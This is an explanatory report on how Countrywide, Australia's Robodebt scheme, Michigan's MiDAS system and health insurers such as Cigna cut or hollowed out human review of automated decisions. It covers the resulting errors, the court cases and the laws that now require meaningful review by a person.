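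Excluding the evidence may have been right for a fraud trial, but it is highly relevant to whether the underwriters had made a difference. On that question, the government pointed out that in December 2007 the division had extended similar practices to its field branches, including removing underwriters and relying on CLUES. By January 2008 those branches had a defect rate above 66 percent. If the other loans had gone through much the same process, they could not show how good the loans would have been with underwriters.

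A fairer test, which neither side's published argument includes, would compare HSSL loans with branch loans made between August and November 2007, before the practices spread. The speed bonuses and the suspended penalty covered the whole division, so this comparison would come close to isolating the effect of removing the underwriter.

Evidence from inside the company suggests that the new process was a cause of the decline in loan quality. One former employee testified that the old workflow had produced good loans. In February 2008 an internal review named Mairone's changes as "root causes" of the decline, and several employees wrote the same in emails. But within a few months the division had changed its training, pay, feedback and approvals, and it had also extended the programme to riskier loans. Any of these changes could have raised the defect rate, and the internal review did not measure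 their effects separately.

Freddie Mac's earlier finding that underwriters were poor at predicting default does not settle the matter either, because it came from a test of how well they judged a borrower's risk. Countrywide's underwriters also had to check the facts entered into CLUES, which the software could not verify.

### The penalty and the reversal

After the verdict, the trial judge imposed a penalty of $1.27 billion on the bank and $1 million on Mairone. He started with the $2.96 billion that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid for the HSSL loans, excluding loans from the branches, and multiplied it by the experts' defect rate of 42.81 percent.

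He had called it "one of the closer cases I've seen in a long time" during the trial. In his 2015 order refusing a new trial, he wrote that the evidence of material misrepresentation was overwhelming.

The appeals court disagreed with him about the law. In *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016), the Second Circuit described a hypothetical company that signs a five-year contract to supply widgets of a certain standard and means to keep its word. Later its production goes wrong, and it knowingly ships bad widgets without telling the buyer. The company has broken its contract on purpose, but it has not committed fraud, because it was honest when it made the promise.

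Countrywide had promised that each loan would be of "investment quality", meaning roughly that the borrower could be expected to repay and that the property was adequate security. It made this promise in contracts signed before the High Speed Swim Lane began. The government offered no proof that anyone intended to break the promise when the contracts were signed, and it identified no false statement outside them. The court therefore ordered judgment for the bank and Mairone.

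Brandon Garrett, a law professor, disputed this reasoning in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Bad Hustle*. Garrett argued that the contract with Fannie Mae applied the promises to each mortgage and described them as "made as of the date transfer is made to us". On that reading, Countrywide made a new promise with every sale, while its managers knew that many of the loans were bad. The court refused to rehear the case in August 2016, and the Justice Department let the deadline for a further appeal pass that November, according to Law360's *United States of America ex re*.

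The reversal cleared the defendants of fraud, but the judges did not find that the loans were good. They had to read the evidence in the government's favour, and said that, read this way, it showed an intentional breach of contract. They did not decide whether the jury should have heard about the other loans, because the bank had already won. Davis Polk's *Second Circuit Reverses $1.3 Billion Penalty* (2016) points out that the government could still win a similar case by proving dishonest intent at signing or a false statement made later.

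### Whether exceptions were the problem

The High Speed Swim Lane removed underwriters who had been checking loans that CLUES had accepted, but the exceptions that CLUES identified could still reach a person, at least on paper. In a September 2007 memo on the reorganisation, Lumsden planned to keep a central group of about five to ten underwriting staff for subprime loans that CLUES had not approved. According to presentation slides from November, loan teams were to pass files to an underwriter only where required.

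The two kinds of review were connected, though. An underwriter who corrected an inflated income might have turned an Accept into a Refer. Once nobody independent checked the data, such a loan would stay an Accept, and the division would see fewer exceptions even though neither its borrowers nor its software had improved.

The recorded motive involved cost only indirectly. Lumsden wrote in a memo that "time is our enemy", and the project's designers had orders to build a process for speed. In late 2007 Mairone wrote that the division needed to reach $1.75 billion to break even. These documents show a business under financial pressure that wanted to sell more loans and sell them sooner, but they do not show managers comparing underwriters' wages with the errors that underwriters caught.

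The cost of review can still explain part of the decision. An underwriter's check took up the underwriter's time and delayed a sale. Managers desperate for volume may consider the delay much more expensive than the wages. Much of the loss from a bad loan would fall on Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, although they could demand that Countrywide buy the loan back. The case therefore supports the idea that firms drop human review when it gets in the way of revenue. It is weaker evidence that they drop it because a long tail of exceptions is costly to review.

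The loans had a high defect rate, but no reliable estimate exists of how many defects underwriters would have prevented. The size of the financial loss is disputed. The government's economist put the loss to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at about $864 million, based on the unpaid balances when borrowers defaulted. In setting the penalty, the trial judge counted the full price of the loans as the loss. The bank objected that this ignored what borrowers had repaid and what the houses were worth, and that the government had to separate losses caused by fraud from those caused by the mortgage crisis.

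The bank and the government disagreed about when human review returned. The bank said the programme ended in April 2008, when underwriters came back. The government put the end in late May, arguing that the returning underwriters only filled in a short checklist and did not clear conditions or underwrite the loans.

### Clayton's checks for Wall Street

Wall Street banks that bought mortgages to package into securities kept their reviewers but often overruled them. Many hired Clayton Holdings, a firm that checked loans against the buyer's guidelines before the purchase. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published Clayton's totals for January 2006 to June 2007. Clayton failed 28 percent of the loans it checked, and the banks "waived in", or accepted anyway, 39 percent of those. The banks therefore accepted about 11 percent of all the loans checked even though those loans had failed the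 review.

Banks had also begun asking for smaller samples, which may have mattered more than the waivers. Suppose a bank is buying 1,000 loans and the failure rate is 28 percent among both checked and unchecked loans. If Clayton checks half of them, about 140 failures remain among the unchecked loans. If it checks a tenth, about 252 remain. The bank would waive in only about 11 of the 28 failures found in the smaller sample, far fewer than the 252 it would buy unchecked.

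Clayton objected to how others read its figures, which do need careful reading. A loan failed if it broke the buyer's guidelines, whether or not the borrower was likely to default. A bank might also have had a sound reason for a waiver, such as a large down payment that offset a high level of debt. The totals do not separate those waivers from ones a bank granted just to complete a purchase. They also do not show whether banks reduced the samples to save money, to close deals faster or to keep the lenders who sold them loans happy.

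## Public benefit claims: backlogs that staff could not review

Countrywide took underwriters off its loans mainly to sell the loans faster. The problem at Australia's Department of Human Services was closer to the one in the cost formula, because its software flagged far more suspicious cases than its staff could review. From 2015 the department settled most of those cases using unconfirmed tax data, and billed people who could not disprove the data. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran for four years before the government accepted that the law did not support it. Over part of the same period, the US state of Michigan used a computer system to automatically accuse unemployed people of fraud, and later withdrew most of the accusations.

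### More matches than reviewers

The department paid benefits through a programme named Centrelink. Payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients with jobs have to report their earnings. From 2004 the department compared those reports with the annual earnings that employers declare to the tax office. The comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Staff investigated about 20,000 of the discrepancies, choosing the riskiest, and left the rest because manual reviews cost too much.

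A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later examined the scheme. Its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), also puts the number of reviews at about 20,000 a year. The department's internal figures were similar. According to a November 2014 email quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department had matches for 260,000 people for the 2013–14 tax year but enough staff for only about 30,000 reviews.

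Each discrepancy was an exception because the software could detect a mismatch but could not explain it. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve it, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. If staff did not have time to review a discrepancy, nothing happened to the recipient. The government might lose money it could have recovered, but nobody was waiting for an answer the way a clinic waits on a pended claim.

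The department had been able to store its matches since 2010–11, so the unexamined ones piled up. By October 2014 it held 866,857 of them from three tax years. At 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have needed 43 years to get through them.

### The budget case

On October 14, 2014, officials from the department met colleagues from the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, to discuss ideas for the next budget. One of them later reported that they had considered "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete".

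The next proposal was to calculate debts automatically from tax data, without asking employers to verify them. Mark Withnell, who managed the department's compliance work, expected this to save nearly A$1 billion over four years. By January 2015 the estimate was A$1.2 billion before costs, or about A$1,380 for each stored match. Officials told ministers that the savings would more than pay for all the other proposals in the same brief.

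The estimate proved far too high. According to the overview that barnoldlaw reproduces, the Royal Commission concluded that the department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the riskiest files from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. For many of the remaining files, the likely recovery may have been worth less than an officer's time, in which case the department had been right not to review them.

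But ministers wanted savings. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014, asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending and told an interviewer he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The May 2015 budget included the scheme in a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from income matching.

DSS staff had warned against the method in 2014. A policy official wrote in November that averaging a person's income was inconsistent with the law, under which earnings are assessed by the fortnight. A DSS lawyer gave similar but more tentative advice in December. In February 2015 ministers received a brief stating that the law would have to change, but the paper that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

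In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, including Morrison. The commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities and did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

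### What replaced the officer's check

Under the new process, a computer system automatically sent the recipient a notice of the discrepancy and a request to explain it online. If the recipient did not reply, gave incomplete information or agreed with the tax office's figure, the system divided the income evenly among the fortnights in the employment period that the employer had reported. When the averaged income was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefits, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, often with a 10 percent penalty.

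The department also stopped using its legal power to obtain records from employers. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, for work done as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others would not help. Trained officers who could compel employers to answer had previously checked discrepancies. That work now fell to recipients, who lacked this power and often did not understand what the department was asking.

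Many recipients never replied to the department's letter, some because they had moved since their last claim and never saw it. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent made contact, so the department could have expected to average most people's income once it automated the process. By January 27, 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

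Replying to the letter did not always help. Many people confirmed their income as asked because the annual total was correct, without knowing that the system would then spread that total across the year. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website, because the savings depended on keeping calls to a minimum.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, whereas its officers used to review 20,000 cases a year.

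### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. The benefit in this invented example is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She truthfully reports no earnings and receives the full A$500 for 13 fortnights, or A$6,500.

Australia's tax year runs from July to June. Her employer reports that it paid her A$26,000 but gives the whole year as her period of employment. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and concludes that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no job. It calculates her overpayment as

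13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

With a 10 percent penalty, the bill is A$6,435, although she owes nothing. If the employer had reported the correct dates, the system would have assigned all her income to the months before her claim and calculated no debt.

Something similar happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. She left a job in November 2010, moved, claimed benefits and told Centrelink that she had stopped work. The tax data showed her working for the same firm all year, and the system gave her a debt of A$5,874.53. She challenged it with bank statements and her employment contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. A debt collector then demanded immediate payment. Centrelink asked for payslips, which she could not get because the business had changed owners several times. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

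Averaging can also produce too small a debt. Under the invented rules, someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 of benefit, but loses nothing if the system averages the income to A$100 a fortnight. The debt is too large for someone who earns A$2,000 and then nothing. That person should lose one A$500 payment, but averaging cuts both payments by A$450, a total of A$900.

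The department had some evidence about which effect was larger. Its planning notes from December 2014 record that averaging increased debts by 13 percent. But in 2017 it told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low.

Glenn gives figures for six people who complained. The system had raised debts against them totalling A$20,597, which fell 92 percent to A$1,717 after reassessment. The department could therefore still find large mistakes once somebody looked at actual earnings. The average error can't be estimated from these cases, because people who complain are more likely than others to have been wronged.

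### Why it took until 2019

Glenn concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate, based on the information the department had when it raised them. One reason was that about 20 percent of people who explained a discrepancy turned out to have no debt, about the same share as under the manual process. But that figure excludes people who never replied, who were the most exposed to averaging. Ministers cited the Ombudsman's report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

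Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside a number of debts because averaged income could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them.

The promised savings also shrank. The department had underestimated how much human work would remain, and the online system worked so badly that the department hired many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

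In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November the government said it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone, and it then settled a test case in which the Federal Court declared the method inadequate. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion, slightly more than the 2015 package was supposed to save.

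The government cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, including some that a proper review would have confirmed in part, so the refunds do not mean that all 381,000 people owed nothing. No reliable rate of false debts exists because the department never collected the evidence needed to calculate one.

Some safeguards have since returned or been strengthened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted both recommendations, but the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed them as "ongoing" that November. By then, the government had finished changing the Cabinet rules, which now require new proposals to make clear whether they need a change in the law.

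### Cost, revenue and the law

Judging by officials' emails, the cost of review almost certainly mattered. The department could afford to examine only about one discrepancy in ten, and its savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. But cost alone was a reason to leave the backlog untouched, as the department had done for years. Officials had a reason to act because they expected to collect more than A$1 billion, and a new minister was asking for proposals.

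The plan was workable only because its legal basis was faulty. A lawful process would have required someone to collect evidence of what people earned each fortnight, and the department avoided that expense by treating an average as proof of a debt. The case is good evidence that an organisation can decide to remove its reviewers because many exceptions are costly to review. But the department also hoped to raise revenue from those exceptions, as well as save on reviewers' wages.

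The department cut exception handling, whereas previously its officers had decided each flagged case that went ahead. But keeping a person in the process would not have been enough to protect recipients. Before the online system was ready, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies and relied on the tax data when people did not respond. Much of the protection under the old process had come from requiring officers to look for evidence before they raised a debt.

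### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), that could find that a person had committed fraud as well as that the person owed money. It ran without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, according to Government Technology, and decided cases going back as far as 2007. The agency also had a backlog, and in September 2014 old cases made up a third of its workload.

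In cases that the agency left entirely to MiDAS, the program identified the suspected fraud, made the finding and set the penalty. Many of the agency's findings, including some that involved staff, relied on averaging a quarter's wages across its weeks. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. If a woman earned $5,200 in January, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest of the quarter, averaging spread her wages over 13 weeks at $400 a week, so she appeared to have hidden earnings in every week of her claim.

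An average cannot show that someone meant to deceive the agency. The Associated Press (2017) reported that state law set the penalty for fraud at 400 percent, which would add $4,000 to a $1,000 overpayment.

The first signs of trouble came in 2015, when the agency withdrew 8,500 cases from a backlog awaiting hearings before judges and gave them to its own staff. Staff affirmed fraud in 8 percent of the first 7,328 they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). A larger review, requested by Sander Levin, a member of Congress, later covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and found that MiDAS had been wrong in 93 percent of those reviewed (Associated Press, 2017). Levin argued that running a fully automated system had broken federal law (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

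The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then examined cases in which staff had played some part. It published interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Its parent, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the final figures for both groups in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

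| Cases reviewed | Results published | Number | Fraud findings not upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn from the queue for a judge | September 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| Decided by computer alone, first batch | December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, interim result | May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer alone, final result | August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final result | August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

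The reversal rate for computer-only cases fell from 93 to 85 percent as the review grew. If the final group included the first batch, the agency reversed about 75 percent of the cases it added later, so the well-known 93 percent figure overstates the error rate for the whole period.

### What an investigator added

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent may not show how many false accusations the investigators prevented. If the agency tended to refer cases with stronger evidence, or those in which the claimant had replied, the investigators would have started with fewer false accusations.

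The investigators may also have relied on the same faulty method as the computer. In the interim review of cases with staff involvement, 72 percent of the reversals were of findings based on averaged quarterly wages. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this averaging, so the agency now reversed those findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures. The gap is therefore between software that used a bad rule and people who often used it too. Investigators free to reject the rule, and with time to obtain weekly wages, might have done much better.

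The later reviewers also had more information. In 15 percent of the interim reversals, they reached the claimant and learned something new, which a careful investigator might have done the first time. In another 7.5 percent, they used information that arrived after the original decision, so no investigator could have considered it at the time.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85 percent is therefore the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support, not the share of people who had received the correct amount. A human reviewer who asked about intent could have prevented many of these findings without changing the computer's benefit calculation.

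The division of cases between the two groups is uncertain. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement and just over 20,000 decided by computer alone. By August it counted 22,589 with staff involvement and 40,195 decided by computer alone. The final review also left out 4,955 cases that people had settled by appealing. Moving cases between the groups, or adding the appeals back, could change both rates.

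Even with those doubts, 44 percent is a poor result for cases an investigator was supposed to have examined. A reviewer who accepts the system's premise can repeat its error, as did the officer who confirmed Ms H's debt.

### Putting people back

Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer in August 2015, before it had measured how often they were wrong. Since then, trained staff have investigated and decided every case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). By January 2017, a new state law barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification. Soon afterwards, the agency agreed to settle a federal lawsuit. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017)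 says the settlement reflected many changes the agency had already made.

The state could restore human decisions quickly, but repairing the damage took much longer. Staff re-examined 62,784 cases and overturned 43,928 findings, and the agency owed $20.8 million in refunds. A further $20 million settlement came in 2024, after nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The two payments overstate the extra cost to the state, because some of the money returned what it should never have collected. But they leave out staff time and losses that a refund would not cover, such as the bankruptcies a state senator described.

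The law did not end complaints. In 2021 Bridge Michigan quoted a lawyer who received daily calls about MiDAS problems similar to the earlier ones. The calls don't show whether the error rate had changed, but they are a reason not to assume that legally required human review works.

Michigan's reason for removing human review is harder to establish than Australia's. The Ford School lists greater efficiency, less fraud and more revenue as the aims of MiDAS. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. The state therefore gained from penalties, including ones it should not have imposed, but this does not prove that officials removed investigators to collect them. The backlog suggests that staff time was scarce, but it does not show that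 anyone compared the cost of investigators with the harm from false findings.

MiDAS could not safely act on a wage mismatch until a person had decided whether the claimant had committed fraud. By removing that review, Michigan had cut exception handling, as Australia had. Appeals, a lawsuit and pressure from Congress later provided oversight from outside the agency. The agency could count its errors only because those challenges led it to reexamine cases it had treated as closed.

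### A disability budget that staff may be unable to change

Australia is changing how it sets budgets under its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. In 2025 Guardian Australia reported on an internal briefing for staff of the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme. According to the briefing, a computer program would generate each person's funding and support plan, and staff would have no discretion to amend it. The changes were due to begin in mid-2026.

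The official description of the process is compatible with that account but does not confirm it. The NDIA explains in *a new way of planning* that a trained assessor will talk to the disabled person about daily life and write a report, which the agency will use to build the budget. It promises that plans will "always be approved by real people". That leaves open whether the person approving a plan can change the amount.

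Public documents from early 2026 did not settle the question. *New framework planning* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) reports that participants in a government consultation said they did not understand how scores from I-CAN, the assessment tool, would affect budgets. In March the disability organisation PWDA (2026) complained that the government had given no details of possible changes to the budget method and had not clearly explained how replacement assessments would work.

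A second Guardian Australia report on the briefing said that the appeals tribunal would lose its power to alter a plan or restore funding, but could send the case back for the NDIA to assess again. A person whose needs the tool measured badly might then go through the same assessment twice, with nobody at either stage able to correct the budget directly.

These plans differ from Robodebt's backlog because a trained assessor would meet each person, and the agency expects its staff to spend more time with participants than before. The agency gives fairness and consistency as its reasons, and neither the official documents nor the reports on the briefing show that it wants to save reviewers' time. Oversight could still weaken if the employee who approves a plan can see that the budget is wrong but cannot change it.

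## Review reduced to a signature: medical claim denials

Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, could overrule the company's PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software. In two months of 2022, they signed more than 300,000 payment denials that the software had prepared, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported these figures in March 2023, citing internal documents.

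### Cheaper to pay than to refuse

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, read the coverage policy and use medical judgement. Typically, staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it and the doctor, called a medical director, reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying a claim required none of this work, so refusing a questionable $200 blood test could cost an insurer more than paying for it.

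In 2010, Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to look for savings. Muney's team listed certain tests and procedures with the diagnoses that justified each one. If the diagnosis on a claim was not among those listed, the software turned the claim down and sent it to a medical director, who signed such denials in batches. Muney said that his earlier team at UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer, had built a similar system.

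Cigna now had three ways to handle a doubtful claim. The table compares them for a hypothetical $200 claim, assuming that a full review costs $300 and a doctor's time costs $200 an hour.

| Method | What happens to the claim | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without review | The insurer pays and nobody looks | $200 |
| Full review | A nurse and a doctor examine it | $300 if they deny it, $500 if they approve it |
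| Bulk sign-off | Software rejects it and a doctor signs | About 7 cents, plus the cost of any appeal |

The duty to review denials had made them expensive, so insurers paid small claims instead. Bulk sign-off removed this protection for patients. Countrywide had removed underwriters who were checking loans, but Cigna had been paying at least some of these claims without review, so it had no reviewers to remove. PXDX was closer to Robodebt, which also let an organisation act on cases that had never been worth an employee's time.

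### One hundred hours

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, or nearly 150 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard with the number of PXDX cases each had handled. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, about 40 hours of work at the average speed in the documents. Former employees said that medical directors saw no patient records. A former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 claims in 10 seconds, which is faster than the average.

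One of the claims Dopke denied was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had taken for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna told him it was not medically necessary. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently looked at the records and still made a poor decision, so a slower review would not have corrected every error.

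### The nerve test

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. The company was paying for every such test without looking at the patient's file. A company presentation that ProPublica obtained estimated that adding the test would lead Cigna to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs.

The saving is about $135 per denial. If a full review cost $300, reviewing the 17,800 claims would cost $5.3 million, more than twice the saving, before counting any claims that reviewers examined and approved. A doctor signing them at 1.2 seconds each would need about six hours a year.

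Appeals were unlikely to erase the saving. Cigna estimated in another document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial, or 890 appeals a year for the nerve test. Even if each appeal cost $300 to handle and Cigna lost every one, it would still keep about $2 million of the saving. Under those assumptions, the denials would save money unless more than about 31 percent of people appealed.

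Cigna added the test even though the presentation said that the denials would "create a negative customer experience" and might raise patients' costs. Some of the 17,800 tests may have been unnecessary, but no published figure shows how many. Muney said that the system was meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or harmful.

Muney's account, though given years later, is direct evidence that the cost of review shaped the system. The 2014 presentation shows a second motive, because its $2.4 million in savings came from paying fewer medical bills. Cigna wanted to refuse claims it had been paying, and nominal review made that affordable.

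### Cigna's account

Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, Cigna said PXDX covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and did not use artificial intelligence. In a statement printed in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that the review happened only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it, and that most patients paid nothing extra after a denial.

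Both points are plausible, though neither shows that the denials were correct. Many contracts bar in-network doctors from billing patients for claims the insurer denies, so the doctor would bear the loss. Van Terheyden, however, did receive a bill. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, questioned the faster-payment explanation because Cigna had previously been paying these claims.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another figure. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They could also reverse a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the test was necessary.

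If a coverage policy allows a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor reviewing a claim with mismatched codes may have little to add, because Cigna's experts already used their judgement when they wrote the policy. Cigna compared PXDX to checks that Medicare has used for years, but according to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic checks stop payment for wrongly coded claims and do not reject claims on medical grounds. A mismatch can come from a clerical mistake or an unusual patient, and the codes alone may not show which. PXDX left that question to the appeal, which the patient or the patient's doctor had to start.

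### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so Drozd did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

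The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. Drozd found that letting an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" contradicted the plans' plain language. He also held that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of a California law that reserves such denials for licensed professionals. He wrote that, at 1.2 seconds a claim, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

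Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, also lost the right to challenge PXDX. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PXDX denial produces a distinctive letter and that the company had sent none to those three, and the patients offered no contrary evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers in several such cases have denied using an algorithm on the plaintiffs' claims, which is hard for a patient to disprove.

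A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the patients ask on October 29 to represent a wider class, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Until a court rules on the facts in one of these cases, the claim that Cigna's doctors approved denials without examining them rests on the company documents and former employees that ProPublica cited.

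### nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns larger bills, for nursing-facility care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict, a program used by its subsidiary naviHealth, override doctors and end coverage too early. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, denied this in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, saying that the tool helps plan recovery and that physicians decide whether care is necessary.

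No court has decided who is right. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The order leaves open whether the program made coverage decisions. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it used the program, what savings it projected, and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. These documents could show whether employees were free to disagree with the program.

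The same order cites a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but other changes in policy or staffing could also have caused it. The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). By September 2026, social media posts had turned this into a claim that the AI had a 90 percent error rate (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*), although the allegation covers only denials that someone appealed. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

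### What the laws require of the reviewer

The California law in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. That rule specifies who must decide but not what the person must read. Newer laws go further:

| Law | Applies from | What it requires beyond a signature |
|---|---|---|
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | January 2025 | The reviewer considers the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
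| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | A person makes the whole adverse decision, because software may not make even part of it |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny care, and the insurer checks the tool's performance at least quarterly |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgement |
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Under regulators' guidance, the reviewer weighs the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result |
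| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | December 2027 for most listed uses | The overseer can understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance, and override or stop it |

Signing 50 denials at once would be hard to reconcile with Arizona's rule. But none of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, so a regulator would still have to work out what the doctor did. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

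Federal politicians have tried to override state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. California's older rule is also less exposed than the newer ones because it reserves the decision for a professional without mentioning AI. It can therefore cover PXDX whether or not PXDX counts as AI.

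Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

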